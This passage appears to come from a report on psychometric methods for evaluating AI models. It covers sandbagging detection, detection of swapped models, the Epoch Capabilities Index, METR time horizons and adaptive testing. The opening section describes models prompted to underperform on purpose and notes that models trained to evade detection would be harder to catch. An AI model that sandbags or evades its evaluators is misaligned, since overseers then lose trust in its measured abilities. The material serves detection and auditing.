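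| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 logits |

Person-fit flagged 80 to 100 percent of the selective runs, depending on the wording of the instruction. It missed most of the uniform runs because a model that becomes more cautious on every item produces much the same pattern as an ordinary, more cautious model.

To catch uniform changes, the researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. This flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests detected 94 to 97 percent of runs for every type of change.

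These rates come from only about 30 runs for each type of change. The comparison also requires an earlier estimate made when the model behaved normally, so it would miss a model that had always faked its answers. The false-alarm rate for the two tests together must be at least 10 percent, because person-fit alone has that rate.

If sandbagging is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag, and an audit flags 95 percent of them and 10 percent of the honest ones. It would flag about nine or ten sandbagging models and 99 honest ones.

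The most important limit is that the models were prompted to underperform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to vary their behaviour would probably be harder to catch, and they did not test the methods on any model trained to evade detection. In their abstract, they claim only that the methods detect "naive sandbagging".

### A swapped model

Most customers use AI models through an API, a connection to a model running on someone else's computers. They can't inspect the model, so a provider could replace it with a smaller, cheaper or older version under the same name.

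An ability test can reveal many such swaps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models and could distinguish 99.5 percent of the 8,911 possible pairs with a 40-item test on at least one of eight benchmarks. Testing on all eight gives an auditor more chances to find a difference, but it also raises the risk of a false alarm.

The other 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark, but their results still differed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. An auditor with stored answers from the original model can therefore compare them with the served model's answers item by item. The researchers tried this by giving 500 items to 16 served models and matching each model to the stored record it agreed with most. This correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries that agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with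 itself on a second run, probably because both names led to the same model.

The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), repeating a test on the same served model typically changed the results on 2.8 percent of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25 percent of TruthfulQA items, where small changes in wording can change the automatic grade. The paper also warns that simple comparisons of output can fail, because answers depend on the provider's settings and software as well as the model.

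One served model's results changed on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items over two months, while the researchers expected resampling to change only 2.0 percent. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but not necessarily that the provider replaced the model. The provider may have changed the software that runs it, or compressed the model to save money.

### Finding the cause of a flag

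A flag shows that a pattern is unusual but doesn't identify the cause. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the possible causes when people take tests. Sinharay recommends combining person-fit results with other evidence, such as seating charts, video or interviews, before concluding that someone cheated. Evaluators of AI models should also rule out faulty answer keys and grading errors, which can make a strong model appear to fail easy items.

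Evaluators can then run experiments to distinguish the remaining explanations. If a model has memorised leaked questions, its accuracy should fall on new versions with different numbers or names but the same difficulty. If it is deliberately underperforming because it recognises the test, its results should change when evaluators remove the cues that it is being tested. To check for a swap, evaluators can give the same items to a copy of the model from a trusted source, with the same settings, and see whether the unusual answers disappear.

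## Can one scale join many benchmarks and track progress over years?

Evaluators drop old benchmarks once most models pass them, so a model from 2022 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. Linking can still place both on one ability scale if a chain of shared models and benchmarks connects them.

This invented example has three models and two benchmarks. Each benchmark counts as one large item with a discrimination of 1, so the log odds of a model's score equal its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

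| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average of available scores | Linked ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 50% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 50% | 3 |

If we set the difficulty of benchmark 1 to zero, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B scored 27 percent on benchmark 2, which puts its ability one logit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C scored 50 percent on benchmark 2, so its ability is also 3. A and C have the same plain average, but on the linked scale C is three logits above A, and we would expect A to score about 5 percent on benchmark 2.

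The link depends only on model B. If B had seen leaked questions from benchmark 1 and would otherwise have scored 73 percent, its true ability would be 1, and C's would be 2 instead of 3. One shared model is also not enough to estimate the second benchmark's discrimination. If the discrimination were 2 rather than 1, C's ability would be 2.5 rather than 3. Real links need many shared models, preferably from different developers.

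Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated what happens to plain averages when scores are missing unevenly. In the most extreme of four settings, eight security products faced six types of attack, and a third of the product-attack scores were missing. One weak product was tested only on easy attacks, while the best was tested mostly on hard ones. The ranking by plain average correlated 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 1.00 for the ranking from a 2PL model. In another setting, with complete data, both methods recovered the true ranking exactly.

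Kang generated all the results from a 2PL and then fitted a 2PL to them, so the near-perfect recovery was almost guaranteed. The simulations show how badly averages can mislead when weak systems aren't given hard tests, but they don't show that real AI models follow the 2PL formula. Kang says real use would need separate validation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known linked scale for AI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its method goes back to work with Google DeepMind by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their formula is a 2PL with whole benchmarks as items:

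score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (ability in item response theory), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, because models keep gaining points over a long stretch of the scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65.

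The formula explained 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code. The newest benchmarks probably also look harder than they are, because too few models have scored well on them to estimate the curve accurately.

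The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible values. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each benchmark now has its own noise level, and scores vary less around the prediction when they are near 0 or 100 percent. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

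A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, a model needs about 35 more ECI points, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, moving from 169 to 174 on the index adds about four percentage points on WeirdML and less than half a point on ARC-AGI. Differences between today's best models on the index therefore depend on the benchmarks in the collection that are harder or have shallower slopes.

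Anthropic keeps its own version, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's version can't be compared with scores on Epoch's.

### Five points at the top

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

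A five-point lead is only slightly larger than the usual movement in the scores. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in that month's *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly as new results arrive, even if its own data have not changed, because all the data are fitted jointly. The switch to the Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

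In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents the ability to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another as one of the new method's main benefits. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 percent. That probability depends on the assumption that a single number can describe each model's capability. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Lee put Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164, so a buyer who wants a model for programming could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

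The Bayesian formula can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch enters it as 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that this choice affects the index. The log odds of 99.9 percent are 6.9, while those of 99.99 percent are 9.2, and the data give no reason to prefer either value.

Epoch's staff have compared the index with a test of real work. For the October version, they gave six models 11 tasks of the kind they do themselves, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent,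 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models share the top of the index. No model met the staff's standard on any task.

Some of the 17 points could be luck. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 17. More likely, the tasks require skills that the benchmarks don't test much, such as gathering context and judging which findings matter. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. The index predicts benchmark scores, but establishing its construct validity as a measure of useful work requires evidence from tasks like these.

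### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a related curve but fixes the difficulties beforehand. It times skilled people on each task and takes the logarithm of that time as the task's difficulty. It then fits a curve to one model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Each AI model has its own slope β, whereas in the 2PL each item does. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 has a 33 percent chance of success on a four-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about half an hour, so quoting the 50 percent horizon alone can overstate what the model does reliably.

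Setting a task's difficulty by how long it takes people avoids several calibration problems. Adding new AI models doesn't change the difficulty of any task, and time is a unit that means something outside the test. But a task that takes people a long time may be tedious for them and easy for a machine. The formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, so it counts any differences in difficulty between them as noise.

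The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points on it roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

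METR now uses version 1.1 of its test. Barry (2026), who worked on METR's response model before taking over the ECI, says in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that the model's assumptions increasingly affect the estimated horizons. A likely reason is that the strongest AI models pass most of the available tasks, so the 50 percent point falls near or beyond the longest tasks and its position depends on the shape of the curve. The same shortage of hard items affects adaptive tests. A very long horizon for a new model is best read as a sign that its horizon is longer than the test can measure well.

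### Ability against computing power

A scale of ability can also help forecast what more training will buy. In Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the researchers assume that a language model's ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

θ = a × log(compute) + b

The researchers estimate a and b separately for each language model, using checkpoints saved during its training. They can then calculate the model's expected accuracy on any benchmark from its ability and the calibrated items. If ten times the compute adds one logit, a model's chance on an item at its own level rises from 50 to 73 percent, but its chance on an item two logits easier rises only from 88 to 95 percent. The same gain in ability therefore produces a steep curve on one benchmark and a flat one on another, and conventional methods have to fit these curves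 separately.

Truong and colleagues tested this on 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. With 50 questions per benchmark, their forecasts were at least as good as those of conventional methods at picking the better option. They describe this as a 99.9 percent reduction in questions, which is right for 50 out of 37,682, but 50 from each of ten benchmarks would make 500, a reduction of 98.7 percent. Neither figure accounts for the calibration.

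They used the probability that a model gives the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong mark. In simulations, this allowed calibration with as few as two test-takers, because two exact probabilities are enough to solve for an item's difficulty and discrimination if the abilities are known. The simulated probabilities came from the response model itself, with errors of only about one percentage point. The relative difficulty of items varies between real models in ways that no formula with one ability captures, so two real models would not be enough.

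The same approach can predict the benefit of repeated attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving an item and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 40 percent chance of at least one success. The researchers tried this on 12 models and 120 questions and call the evidence preliminary.

### What does a straight line mean?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of their units a year. The fit uses no release dates, so the method doesn't force a linear trend. On the current index, that rate is about 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor. At that rate, Fable 5.2 would score 16 to 20 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, but it scores 24 points higher. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the recent trend, but note that it is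 a single data point.

Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the index. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, the last model's horizon is 64 times the first's. Progress is then a straight line on a chart of index scores and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there are no grounds for calling either chart the right one. Within limits, a unit of temperature represents the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a theory that would make one unit of capability equal to another. The ECI's spacing comes from its assumed logistic curve, on which going from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark is one step and going from 50 to 88 percent is two.

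Changing the curve for every benchmark at once would matter little. Lewis notes that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. The more serious assumption is that all benchmarks share the same curve apart from its position and slope. This could fail if, for example, half of a benchmark's items had a difficulty of −3 and the other half 3, all with a discrimination of 1. A model that improves from −3 to −1 would gain 20 percentage points, while one that improves from −1 to 1 would gain only 10, because it has already solved most of the easy items and can't yet solve the hard ones. A logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where this benchmark's curve is flat, so it would make the second improvement look too small.

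Benchmark designers add to the problem because they aim at the current frontier. If new benchmarks differ systematically from old ones in ways the shared curve can't represent, the error may look like a change in the speed of progress. Lewis suggests this could explain part of the acceleration that both the ECI and time horizons show from 2024. Barry considers the evidence for that acceleration, which followed the arrival of reasoning models, "pretty conclusive". The timing supports Barry, since a new training method is an obvious cause. But if designers changed both sets of tasks in response to the same models, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch could test this by refitting the trend with other curve shapes, and with only benchmarks that existed before 2024. The acceleration would probably be an artefact if it disappeared under these tests. Even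 if it survived, Lewis's objection to taking its size literally would still stand.

The distances between models on a scale can change a lot while their ranking barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality, and estimates that the adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for leaked questions, the old and new rankings of models had a correlation of 0.998, but the price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated decline. A stable ranking, which supporters of a scale often offer as proof that it is robust, therefore doesn't show that a rate of change measured on that scale is robust.

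Many forecasts also rest on less evidence than their charts suggest. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 selected systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, too few to establish how one depends on the other. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's test. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so an error in the tasks or methods would affect them all. The audit doesn't cover every system, but a forecaster who needs both measures would face much the same gaps.

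A new version of a test can change the measured rate of progress even when the models stay the same. Across seven models that took both versions of METR's test, each doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to 1.21 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of six months on the old version would therefore become about five months on the new one. Costa also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, using six shared models. A one-point gap between models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro when scores were measured in percentage points, but gaps were about the same size on both tests (a ratio of 0.98) when measured in log-odds. Whether the harder test widens the gaps between models therefore depends on the scale used.

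These comparisons had so few shared models that they could reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent distortion would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, if their results were as noisy and as widely spread as these. Test designers could get enough shared models by rerunning a fixed set of older and newer models, from several developers, whenever they revise a benchmark.

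## When should an evaluator use an adaptive test instead of a fixed one?

An evaluator can use a response model without running an adaptive test, whether to estimate ability from the results of a fixed benchmark, link benchmarks, or help pick a short set of items that every AI model takes. Only adaptive selection gives different AI models different items. Government evaluators have begun to use response models, but their published evaluations apply them to fixed benchmarks.

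### Who has adopted these methods?

Stanford's HELM is the clearest case of adaptive selection in a working evaluation framework. Truong and colleagues added an optional adaptive mode that uses their published item difficulties. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration, using 200 questions from Civil Comments, a test of recognising toxic comments. Adaptive selection estimated the model's ability much more accurately than random selection. However, this result covers only one model and one dataset, and an optional mode falls well short of a leaderboard that ranks models by adaptive tests.

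In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommended that leading AI laboratories and evaluators adopt item response theory for safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, which lists the paper among its research, but the recommendation is not government policy. Much of the advice, including the factor analysis, the fixed 25-item tests and the person-fit checks, does not require adaptive testing.

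In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published NIST AI 800-3, a document on statistical models for evaluation. In the announcement, *New Report*, the agency urges evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a particular set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an AI model always gets the same 120 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60 percent, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy, that figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

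NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models. The simplest version, essentially the Rasch model, predicts the log odds of a right answer from a term for the AI model and a random term for the question. On data from 22 language models, the method gave narrower error margins than simple averages but required more assumptions. NIST also found that the difficulty labels GPQA Diamond's question writers gave their questions were only weakly related to how difficult they were for the models, so such labels are a poor substitute for calibration. NIST's guidance is about analyzing results, and NIST does not recommend adaptive selection in it.

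NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fitted a Rasch model to results from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks when it assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 400-point difference on CAISI's scale corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It came closest to shortening a test when it ran DeepSeek on only some of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and used the Rasch model to estimate the full score.

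### Four uses compared

| Use | Cost per item | Models for calibration | Precision needed | Need for outside checks | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | Usually low | Earlier models and runs | Enough to see a trend | Low | Adaptive if ability changes a lot, otherwise fixed |
| Public leaderboard | Low to moderate | Many | High near the top | High | Fixed, with ability estimates alongside |
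| Release decision | Small compared with the stakes | Few of similar strength | High near the threshold | High | Full fixed test |
| Agents on long tasks | High | Dozens of public runs | Depends on the decision | Varies | Adaptive for screening, fixed for close comparisons |

### Checks during training

Adaptive tests suit a developer who tests a model every few days, because the developer can spread the work of calibration over many tests and no outsider has to reproduce each result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to monitor checkpoints and to detect changes caused by fine-tuning, compression or new system prompts. Adaptive tests are most useful early in training, when the model's ability changes most.

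Later versions of a product are usually closer together in ability, which favours a fixed test. She and Lin deployed a fixed test for their data-analysis agent even though their best adaptive test was more accurate. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but an adaptive test has to choose them one at a time. With a fixed set, developers also know the workload beforehand and can see which questions a change has made the agent fail.

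The fixed set needed little calibration data. A 200-question set built from 14 runs on a single day had an average error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for one built from four weeks of runs. She and Lin also used their original set, without recalibrating it, on 299 runs of five other families of agents. Its error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions.

The simpler adaptive test, based on the Rasch model, did badly when it was short. With 50 questions, its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for random questions and 3.3 for the fixed set. A developer should therefore compare an adaptive test with both alternatives on past runs before relying on it.

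### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards have the most calibration data, and their models differ widely in ability, so adaptive testing could rank them with many fewer questions. But a developer whose model drops a place may object that its rival answered different questions.

With a fixed test, anyone can compare two models' answers question by question. An adaptive test can give the models different items, so it relies on the response model to put them on one scale. If item difficulties have drifted, a losing developer who disputes the comparison may be right, but showing this requires the item parameters and probably a new calibration. An evaluator who wants an adaptive leaderboard could also give every model a common block of items, and let a developer who contests a close result have its model tested on the rival's items.

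Another objection is that developers may train on the items that the selection rule picks most often, which they can identify if the bank and its parameters are public. Suppose a model can solve half of the 100 most informative items in a bank of 5,000, and its developer trains it to solve all of them. Its accuracy on the whole bank rises by only one percentage point. But on a 40-item test that takes half its items from those 100 and half from other items that the model has a 50% chance of solving, it would get about 30 right instead of 20. An adaptive test would respond with harder items, which would partly correct the estimate, but only if the developer had not trained on those too.

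Limiting how often each item appears reduces this problem, and including some randomly drawn items can help detect it. A private bank prevents developers from memorising the items or training directly on them, at least until they leak. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of its textbook, explains that developers can still train for that type of question, and that they can learn from their scores by submitting many versions and keeping whichever changes raise the score. One remedy, the Ladder algorithm, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin.

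An adaptive test can reveal how individual answers were marked. If the next item is harder, the last answer was probably right, so a company that records the questions sent to its model can infer some of the marks. Sending items in batches makes the marks more difficult to infer.

When test items are secret, outsiders can't find wrong answer keys or judge whether the items measure the claimed ability. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends publishing a definition of the ability and practice tests, while keeping the real test private. Evaluators could also publish retired items and let independent reviewers inspect the bank under a confidentiality agreement. Some critics still couldn't check a current result, but this would be better than asking everyone to trust the evaluator.

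Private items don't require adaptive selection. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a fixed set that included non-public benchmarks, and the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The developer's own results had put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with models about two months old. Leaked questions could explain part of this gap, and so could the choice of benchmarks. NIST has also launched a programme to test models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

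### Release decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model has two reasons to run the full test. The developer needs the result only once or a few times, and a wrong decision could cost far more than the test. The model may also be stronger than every model in the calibration data.

A release decision may also depend more on a few particular tasks than on average ability. Suppose that 3 of 200 tasks would reveal a dangerous skill. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all three 61 percent of the time. An adaptive test could do worse, because it avoids tasks that seem much too hard or too easy for the model. Safety evaluators should normally test for every type of serious harm, even with tasks that add little information about overall ability.

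There is also little evidence on how short tests affect release decisions. She and Lin did not measure how often their methods would miss a decline in quality or raise a false alarm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a short test can reproduce a benchmark score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in use. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because the right response can depend on context and values.

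Adaptive testing is still useful before and after the full test. A short adaptive test can show developers early that a model is approaching a threshold. If the model scores close to the threshold on the full test, the evaluator can add items matched to its ability until the result is clear, provided the item bank has enough of them. If there are too few, the estimate will have a wide margin of error. NIST gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a wider interval for hacking ability than other models because the estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

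### Agents on long tasks

Adaptive testing saves the most per item on agent benchmarks. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). The best evidence on adaptive selection comes from *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026), which used public records of 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When Johnson and Helm tested a system, they excluded from the calibration all systems built on the same model family. The table gives the average error in the estimated full score, using a 2PL in every case.

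| Tasks run | SWE-bench, random | SWE-bench, adaptive | Terminal-Bench, random | Terminal-Bench, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 points | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

By the square-root rule, 20 adaptive tasks are about as informative as 35 to 40 random ones. This saves $30 to $40 per system if each task costs $2, as Johnson and Helm assume. The scoring has to account for how the tasks were selected. On Terminal-Bench, the plain pass rate on 20 adaptive tasks differed from the full-benchmark score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks.

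An agent also leaves a trace, a record of its steps and tool calls, which contains more information than a pass or a fail. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarise each trace and compared the summaries with those of earlier systems. Combining this comparison with the 2PL cut the error after one random SWE-bench task from 12.7 to 8.1 points, but after 20 tasks the gain was only half a point. The method also carries a practical risk, as one provider banned their account because it took the mass summarising for an attempt to copy its model's reasoning.

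Ge and colleagues get a better starting point by giving the language model and the scaffold separate abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

If an agent's model and scaffold have both appeared in other combinations, the sum of their estimated contributions predicts how the new pairing will perform. Before the new agent had attempted any task, this prediction had an average error of 0.79 logits. Random testing needed about ten tasks to match that, and by about 40 tasks it was about as accurate as adaptive testing. The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues caution that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

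*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing tasks only for their information tends to select very hard, similar tasks and makes estimates of the full score worse. Its method divides the tasks into difficulty levels and picks the most informative ones within each. Task difficulties also need careful interpretation. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that they can reflect strict grading or infeasible tasks, and that an agent's estimated ability can reflect its tools.

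Many agent tasks award points for partial success, which the usual response models ignore. ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), has 41 vulnerabilities with 16 possible achievements each. Treating these as 656 separate items would greatly overstate the precision, because an agent that fails at an early stage will probably miss the later achievements too. The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, handles ordered stages by giving each its own difficulty. Among agents that finish with either k − 1 or k points, the chance of k is

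1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b_k)))

Ge and colleagues leave this extension to future work. Repeated attempts are easier to handle, because the response model can predict the number of successes. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, used this approach for 250 tasks with four attempts each. The estimated abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their pass rates. The model also estimated that even the strongest agent had less than a 50 percent chance of solving 66 of the tasks (95 percent interval, 48 to 78 tasks).

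Developers who want to choose the best of several agents can adapt how many tasks each agent attempts instead of which questions it gets. In successive halving, which requires no calibration, every agent attempts a few tasks, the weaker half drops out, and the rest attempt more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that successive halving reached its target for choosing well on SWE-bench at 6.6 percent of the cost of testing every agent in full. To compare two versions of one agent, *DeltaSelect* (2026) builds a fixed set of tasks that fits a budget, and first runs those tasks in the intended scaffold to check their cost and whether they leave room for improvement.

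Waiting time may matter as much as money. If each task takes half an hour, 20 adaptive tasks in sequence take ten hours, while 40 random tasks in parallel take about half an hour. Running the adaptive tasks in batches of five would cut the ten hours to two.

### What should a report of an adaptive result disclose?

NIST asks evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics, and an adaptive test has more of them than a fixed one. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). For an adaptive result, a reader would also need to know:

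- **The calibration:** the response model and any priors, the number, names and release dates of the calibrating models, and how well the response model predicted answers it had not seen.
- **The bank:** its size, topics and range of difficulty, who checked it for faults, and whether the developer could have seen the items.
- **The procedure:** the rules for starting, choosing items and stopping, any limits on content or repetition, and the random seed.
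- **The record:** every item given, with the answer and mark. If the items are secret, the report should give their number by topic and difficulty and name an outside reviewer who has seen them.
- **The result:** the ability estimate, what fixes its scale, its standard error, and whether that error allows for uncertainty in the item parameters. The report should say if the test stopped because it ran out of suitable items.
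- **An independent check:** plain accuracy on a random or common set of items, next to the accuracy that the response model predicts. Any estimate of accuracy should say whether it refers to this benchmark or to similar questions in general.
- **The set-up:** the prompt, scaffold, tools, spending limit and number of attempts, including earlier attempts at the same test.

The way a test is set up can change a score by more than adaptive selection improves the estimate. For its mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that GLM-5.2's developer recommended, and it notes that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

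An evaluator with a secret bank can also publish a cryptographic hash that covers the bank, the item parameters and the selection code before testing begins. The hash is a short string that reveals nothing useful about the items but would change if anyone altered any of these files. An auditor with access to the files could later confirm that they match the hash, replay the test from the recorded answers and check that the evaluator followed the same rules for every model.
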